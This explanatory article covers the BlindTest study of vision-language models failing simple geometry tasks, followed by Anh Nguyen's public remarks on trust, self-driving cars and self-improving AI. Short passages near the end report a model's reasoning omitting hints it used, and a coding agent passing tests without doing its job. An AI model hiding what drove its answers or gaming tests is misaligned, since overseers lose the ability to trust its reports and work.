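Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text. By 2024 they scored above 90% on some tests about charts and diagrams. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BlindTest, a set of seven much simpler tasks. The team, with Nguyen as last author, drew all the images from scratch so that no model could have memorized the answers.

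In one task, the model sees two filled circles of the same size and must say whether they overlap or touch. The gap between them ranges from −0.25 diameters (a clear overlap) to 0.5 diameters. For circles 96 pixels across on a canvas 384 pixels wide, a gap of 0.05 diameters is about 5 pixels, which is narrow but visible. The 768 images vary in canvas size, diameter, gap and direction, and each model answered two wordings of the question. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 93.62%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.82%, Claude 3 Sonnet 86.46% and GPT-4o 75.91%. Most errors came when the circles nearly touched, but GPT-4o still made some when the gap was 0.5 diameters, as wide as a circle's radius.

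This was the easiest task for the models. The table covers all seven tasks, with overlapping circles and pentagons as separate rows:

| Task | Chance | Mean of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count where two lines cross | 33.33% | 56.84% | 75.36% |
| Two circles | 50.00% | 86.70% | 90.82% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77% | 79.36% | 87.88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.00% | 39.44% | 66.46% |
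| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.00% | 30.99% | 77.71% |
| Count nested squares | 25.00% | 74.99% | 92.08% |
| Count a grid's rows and columns | 4.55% | 47.35% | 74.26% |
| Count routes on a subway map | 33.33% | 48.90% | 58.19% |

The overall mean was 58.07%. Some errors came from prior knowledge. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, presumably because the Olympic logo has five rings. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by asking models to count and identify things in pictures of popular subjects, where prior knowledge interferes. *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) used the same idea with six-legged animals and an Adidas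 logo with two stripes.

The journal Nature Communications AI & Computing has accepted an extended version of the BlindTest paper, which reports an average of 46% for eight models, according to Wingard (2026), in *Doctoral student in CSSE is lead author on research paper*. Wingard doesn't name the models. The average is lower than in 2024 most likely because the choice of models was different, since newer models have generally done better on the test.

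### Captured, then lost

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features, a projection layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model combines them with the question and writes the answer. Any of the three could lose the information about the gap between the circles.

To find out which, Nguyen's doctoral student Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that can only compute a weighted sum of the features. They trained probes on thousands of images of the two circles and of the crossing lines, without changing the VLM. In two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, the probes were at least 99.47% accurate on features taken before the projection layer and at least 99.58% accurate on features taken after it. The complete models scored only 73% to 84% on the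 circles and 33% to 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%. The information had therefore reached the language model, which failed to turn it into the right words. Rahmanzadehgervi described the problem to Wingard as a bottleneck in which the model tries to carry every detail of the image into language at once, in case someone asks about it, and small details get lost.

The probes had the advantage of training on thousands of labeled examples of a single question, while the VLM has to answer any question without practice. Their success proves that the information is there, but not that a language model could easily use it. Other work partly supports the diagnosis. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three VLMs and found that the visual evidence for a correct answer is readable in the middle layers of the language model but has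 little effect on the output until the last layers. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) attributes more of the problem to the projection layer, where 40% to 60% of an image's nearest neighbors change. Both could be true, since a layer can scramble fine detail in photographs and still preserve whether two circles touch. A separate study in Nature Machine Intelligence found similar deficits on tests that neuropsychologists use with patients. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs, one of the study's researchers, suggested that the cause lies in training, because captions usually name objects and few describe exactly where a line runs.

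### Objections and newer models

To check whether bad prompts caused the low scores, the team tried adding worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and having a model improve the prompt, but none of these raised accuracy. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 66% to 100% on counting circles when the circles were spaced apart, so the prompt's wording did not explain its errors. Longer reasoning didn't help at the time either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75%, and its version that reasons before answering scored 71.59%.

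The choice of tasks is easier to criticize, because the team looked for things that models get wrong, and people don't normally use VLMs to count nested squares. Nguyen told TechTalks (*Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests*, 2024) that the tasks came from maps and directed graphs, which the team simplified until it had the plainest images that still caused failures. The tasks are therefore relevant to reading a subway map, but they can't show how often a model fails in everyday use. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) disliked the paper's title and framing because he thought that trouble with geometry didn't justify calling the models blind, or comparing them to a person with myopia, as the first version did. The later probes support Willison on this point, because they show that the encoder registers the gap almost perfectly, which means the model isn't short-sighted.

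The 46% score no longer describes the best models. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported in 2026 that three of its Qwen3.5 models scored between 96.7% and 97.0% on BlindTest, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5 mini. Why models improved is less clear. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had suspected that models do badly because they process the image before the question, and Qwen says it now trains on images and text together from an early stage. But Qwen3.5 also reasons before answering by default, and BlindTest's images and code are public, so developers can train on similar pictures.

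Other tests suggest the improvement is partly specific to BlindTest. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles that small children can do, the same Qwen3.5 models scored between 29.6% and 34.8% without using code. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that the best model it covers counted 3-D blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while people scored 100%. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% in August 2026 on the test by Vo and colleagues.

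Students have done much of the lab's recent work. In March 2026, undergraduates Brandon Collins and Logan Bolton, a co-author of the BlindTest paper, presented a study of real people's photo-editing requests (McAdory, 2026, *Students in CSSE tackle AI image editing questions, present research at conference*). AI editors did worst on small, precise changes and often altered faces without being asked, but users preferred their results for open-ended requests such as making a picture look crazy. Bolton said that most earlier research had relied on academic benchmarks that don't reflect what users want.

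That complaint connects most of these projects. A classifier with good ImageNet scores failed to recognize a tilted bus, heatmaps with good localization scores didn't reliably help people, and models that could answer questions about charts couldn't tell whether two lines crossed. BlindTest is now a standard benchmark too, but a model can score 97% on it and still fail most toddler-level puzzles.

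## What Nguyen has said about trust, explanation and self-improving AI

If a good benchmark score doesn't show that a system will work, people need another way to decide when to rely on it. Reporters began asking Nguyen about this in 2019, when the study of unusual poses drew press attention. His answers were mostly brief, and some of the articles garbled the research.

### A firetruck, a school bus and a taxi

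Gizmodo interviewed Nguyen by phone about the pose study, evidently in early 2019. He said that a classifier can mistake a slightly rotated firetruck for a school bus "with almost near-certain confidence." This was one of the more striking cases, since the classifier's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. Gizmodo also reported that networks misclassified objects 97% of the time after slight changes in position. That overstated the effect of small changes, because the 97% figure comes from completely random poses, and the team tested small changes separately.

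When asked for examples other than car crashes, Nguyen mentioned warehouse robots, home robots that look for lost keys, airport baggage scanners and military target recognition. In all of these, objects can lie at any angle. Vehicles on a road are nearly always upright, so by this reasoning objects in a suitcase may be harder to classify than vehicles on a street.

He also distinguished errors that follow a tiny change to a familiar view from errors on views that no photographer had captured, such as when the network mistook a taxi for a forklift. New training images can supply a missing view, but they may not help a classifier that changes its answer after a slight turn, because it has probably seen plenty of similar views already.

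Nguyen thought that recognition from images alone had no general solution. He called adding more data a "quick and dirty hack" that makes models more reliable but can take millions of examples. When his team tried it, it helped very little with objects outside the added set. For self-driving cars, he said, the current solution was to add more sensors and not depend on images alone. Lidar, for example, measures distance with laser pulses, so it can detect something solid ahead even if the classifier can't identify it.

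### Three reasons for explanations

In July 2019, Nguyen told Anthony that machines' decisions need explanations that people can understand. He said these explanations help gain users' trust, improve the algorithms, and comply with "current and future legal regulations" on AI that uses sensitive human data.

The first two aims can conflict, because an explanation helps a programmer most when it reveals that the system is wrong, which should lower trust. In Nguyen's later experiments with dog breeds, however, similar photographs made people more willing to accept the classifier's mistakes. An explanation can therefore gain users' trust and still leave them worse off. By 2022 he was describing the goal differently, telling McAdory that he wanted users to be able to assess and debug a system.

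The European Union's data protection regulation, which had applied since May 2018, was an obvious example of such a law at the time, though Nguyen did not name one. It requires organizations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. A heatmap might not provide that, since people in the 2021 study did about as well with a map that ignored the classifier.

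### Trust depends on the task

That October, the journal Nature ran a feature on how easily deep neural networks can be fooled, and Nguyen was one of its main sources. He discussed it in Business Alabama's *How Much Should You Trust AI?* He said nobody could explain why small changes fool these machines, and added, "Maybe their decisions are not so trustworthy."

He did not conclude that people should avoid the machines altogether. He said someone is unlikely to interfere with a robot that moves boxes, but "a car is a different story." Even a car may be fine if nobody acts maliciously and the city doesn't change much. He also asked whether people should trust machines in medicine, but his quoted remarks don't include an answer.

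Nguyen considered self-driving technology "already somewhat mature." He accepted that a car might occasionally make a big mistake and kill someone, but thought that under normal conditions such cars were even safer than human drivers. He worried more about attackers, who could make a car ignore stop signs or feed its camera something it had never seen. Although random poses had fooled classifiers in his own research without any attacker, an attacker can make a rare failure common. A scene that confuses a car once in ten million miles hardly affects the car's average safety, but someone who knows about the scene can set it up at a busy intersection every morning.

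One of two apparent mistakes in Business Alabama's account of the research is that it credits the fooling paper with showing that almost imperceptible changes can make a network mistake a lion for a library. That result came from Szegedy and colleagues. The fooling paper's abstract mentions it as earlier work, which probably caused the mix-up. The article's next sentence correctly describes Nguyen's own result, images that people can't recognize at all.

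The other is a quotation in which Nguyen describes rotating an object slightly, "such that there is only a 3 percent change." The pose study does not report this result. He may have said "chance," since the classifier was right on about 3% of random poses, though those rotations were not slight. Or he may have meant that a 10-degree turn, which is typically enough to cause an error, is about 3% of a full turn. The article's example of a stop sign knocked slightly askew is in the magazine's words, not Nguyen's.

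### Self-driving cars since 2019

Nguyen told Business Alabama that self-driving was "very near, within 10 years," a period that ends in 2029. Part of the prediction came true sooner. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area, and it later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. But the magazine described the forecast as being about "your car." A taxi company chooses where its cars run, maps the streets in advance and can send help when a car gets stuck. In 2025 nearly all privately owned cars with driver-assistance systems still needed an attentive driver.

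Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, in line with what Nguyen had told Gizmodo about sensors. Tesla instead began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras.

His statement that self-driving cars were safer than people under normal conditions went beyond what anyone could show in 2019, at least for deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars were equally dangerous, the probability that they would drive *n* hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−1.09*n*). This falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, a figure the RAND Corporation published in 2016. Test fleets had driven far less than that by 2019, mostly with a person ready to take over. Later evidence on injuries is more favorable to Nguyen's statement. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than expected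 from human drivers in the same areas.

In 2020 a team at the security company McAfee showed that the attacks he feared are possible. They put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in some 2016 Teslas read it as 85. But one of the industry's most damaging failures in the years after his interview involved no attacker. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then misjudged the collision and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The accident resembled the unfamiliar scenes in Nguyen's pose study more than the hacking he had put first.

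### Slow thinking

Nguyen's next substantial public statement, on how to handle such scenes, came when McAdory reported his CAREER award on March 30, 2022. Nguyen said that people can think "deliberately, iteratively, and critically" and that machines cannot. The system he planned would think slowly and look up supporting facts before deciding. McAdory compared this to people looking things up on Wikipedia and Google.

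An ordinary classifier can't do this. It processes each image once, using the same amount of computation for a bus in sunlight as for a bus on its side in the snow.

Current reasoning models work differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running its network once for each token and taking into account what it has already written. If it writes 2,000 tokens of working before it answers, it has run the network 2,000 times, and later steps can use or correct earlier ones. OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length in this way, in September 2024. To look up facts, the model writes a search query, and an ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from there and can search again if the results aren't enough.

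Machines now do roughly what Nguyen said in 2022 they could not. Others were already working on the same ideas. Two months before the interview, Google researchers had shown that large language models solve more math problems when prompted to write out the steps. Nguyen's plan was limited to improving image classifiers, while most of the progress came from language models. Extra reasoning doesn't always help with images. On BlindTest, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

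Nguyen also wanted users to be able to ask of a system, "What's its thought process?" Users can't simply take a reasoning model's written steps as the answer, because the steps can leave out what decided the result. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and selected the cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

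### From general to self-improving AI

Auburn Engineering lists artificial general intelligence among Nguyen's research interests. The term has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. McAdory (2024), in *Artificial intelligence fall lecture series kicks off Friday, Sept. 6*, announced a panel on the subject for November 1, 2024, with Nguyen, Sathya Aakur of Auburn, and Santu Karmaker, a former Auburn colleague who had moved to the University of Central Florida. The organizers asked in the announcement whether AI would eventually equal or surpass human general intelligence, and what such an AI would be like. Their questions are not evidence of what Nguyen expects.

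Two years later, on November 12, 2026, he gave a talk titled "Coding Agents, Automatic Loops and Recursive Self-Improving Superintelligence." AI@AU, the university's AI initiative, hosted it. *Fall 2026 AI@AU Forum kicks off Thursday, Sept. 3* (McAdory, 2026) described a program of five speakers that included Giang Nguyen but not Anh Nguyen. Giang Nguyen, evidently Anh Nguyen's former doctoral student, now works at Guide Labs and was to speak about language models that people can inspect and control.

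According to Auburn Engineering, the talk was about how quickly AI systems are getting better at planning, writing and testing software while people supervise them less and less. In the headline of its December 3 article about the talk, the college credited Nguyen with the view that AI agents are "opening the door to self-improving systems." In the version distributed by Targeted News Service, the reporter begins by asking what happens when AI can write its own code. The college's summary includes no forecast or assessment of the risks.

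In these interviews and announcements, Nguyen also takes no position on whether governments should regulate AI more strictly or companies should slow its development. His 2019 remark about legal compliance comes closest, but there he describes the law as something developers have to satisfy and doesn't argue for more or less regulation. The description of AI as perhaps the foremost threat to civilization comes from Giang Nguyen's dissertation, not from his adviser, Anh Nguyen.

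The terms in the talk's title describe quite different levels of achievement. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, changing code and running programs. It writes code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In an automatic loop, it repeats this without waiting for a person to approve each round. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, report that agents that can improve themselves from experience are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

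Recursive self-improvement is the proposed route from one to the other. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) argues that repeated optimization doesn't qualify by itself, because a gain must also make the system better at producing later gains. For example, if an agent makes a program 10% faster in each of five rounds but gets no better at speeding up programs, that is only repeated optimization. It would become recursive if the agent rewrote its own method of finding improvements and the new method worked better in the next round.

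Even then, progress might not accelerate. If the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. For each round to add more than the last, the system must get better at finding improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find. By Wen's account, studies up to September 2026 showed that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but the studies had not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

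Wen identifies the quality of feedback as one of the main constraints, and Nguyen's doctoral work includes an early example of the problem. His evolutionary program also ran in an automatic loop, with a classifier's confidence as its only feedback, and it accumulated images that scored highly but depicted nothing. A coding agent whose only feedback is test results can similarly write software that passes every test but doesn't do its job.
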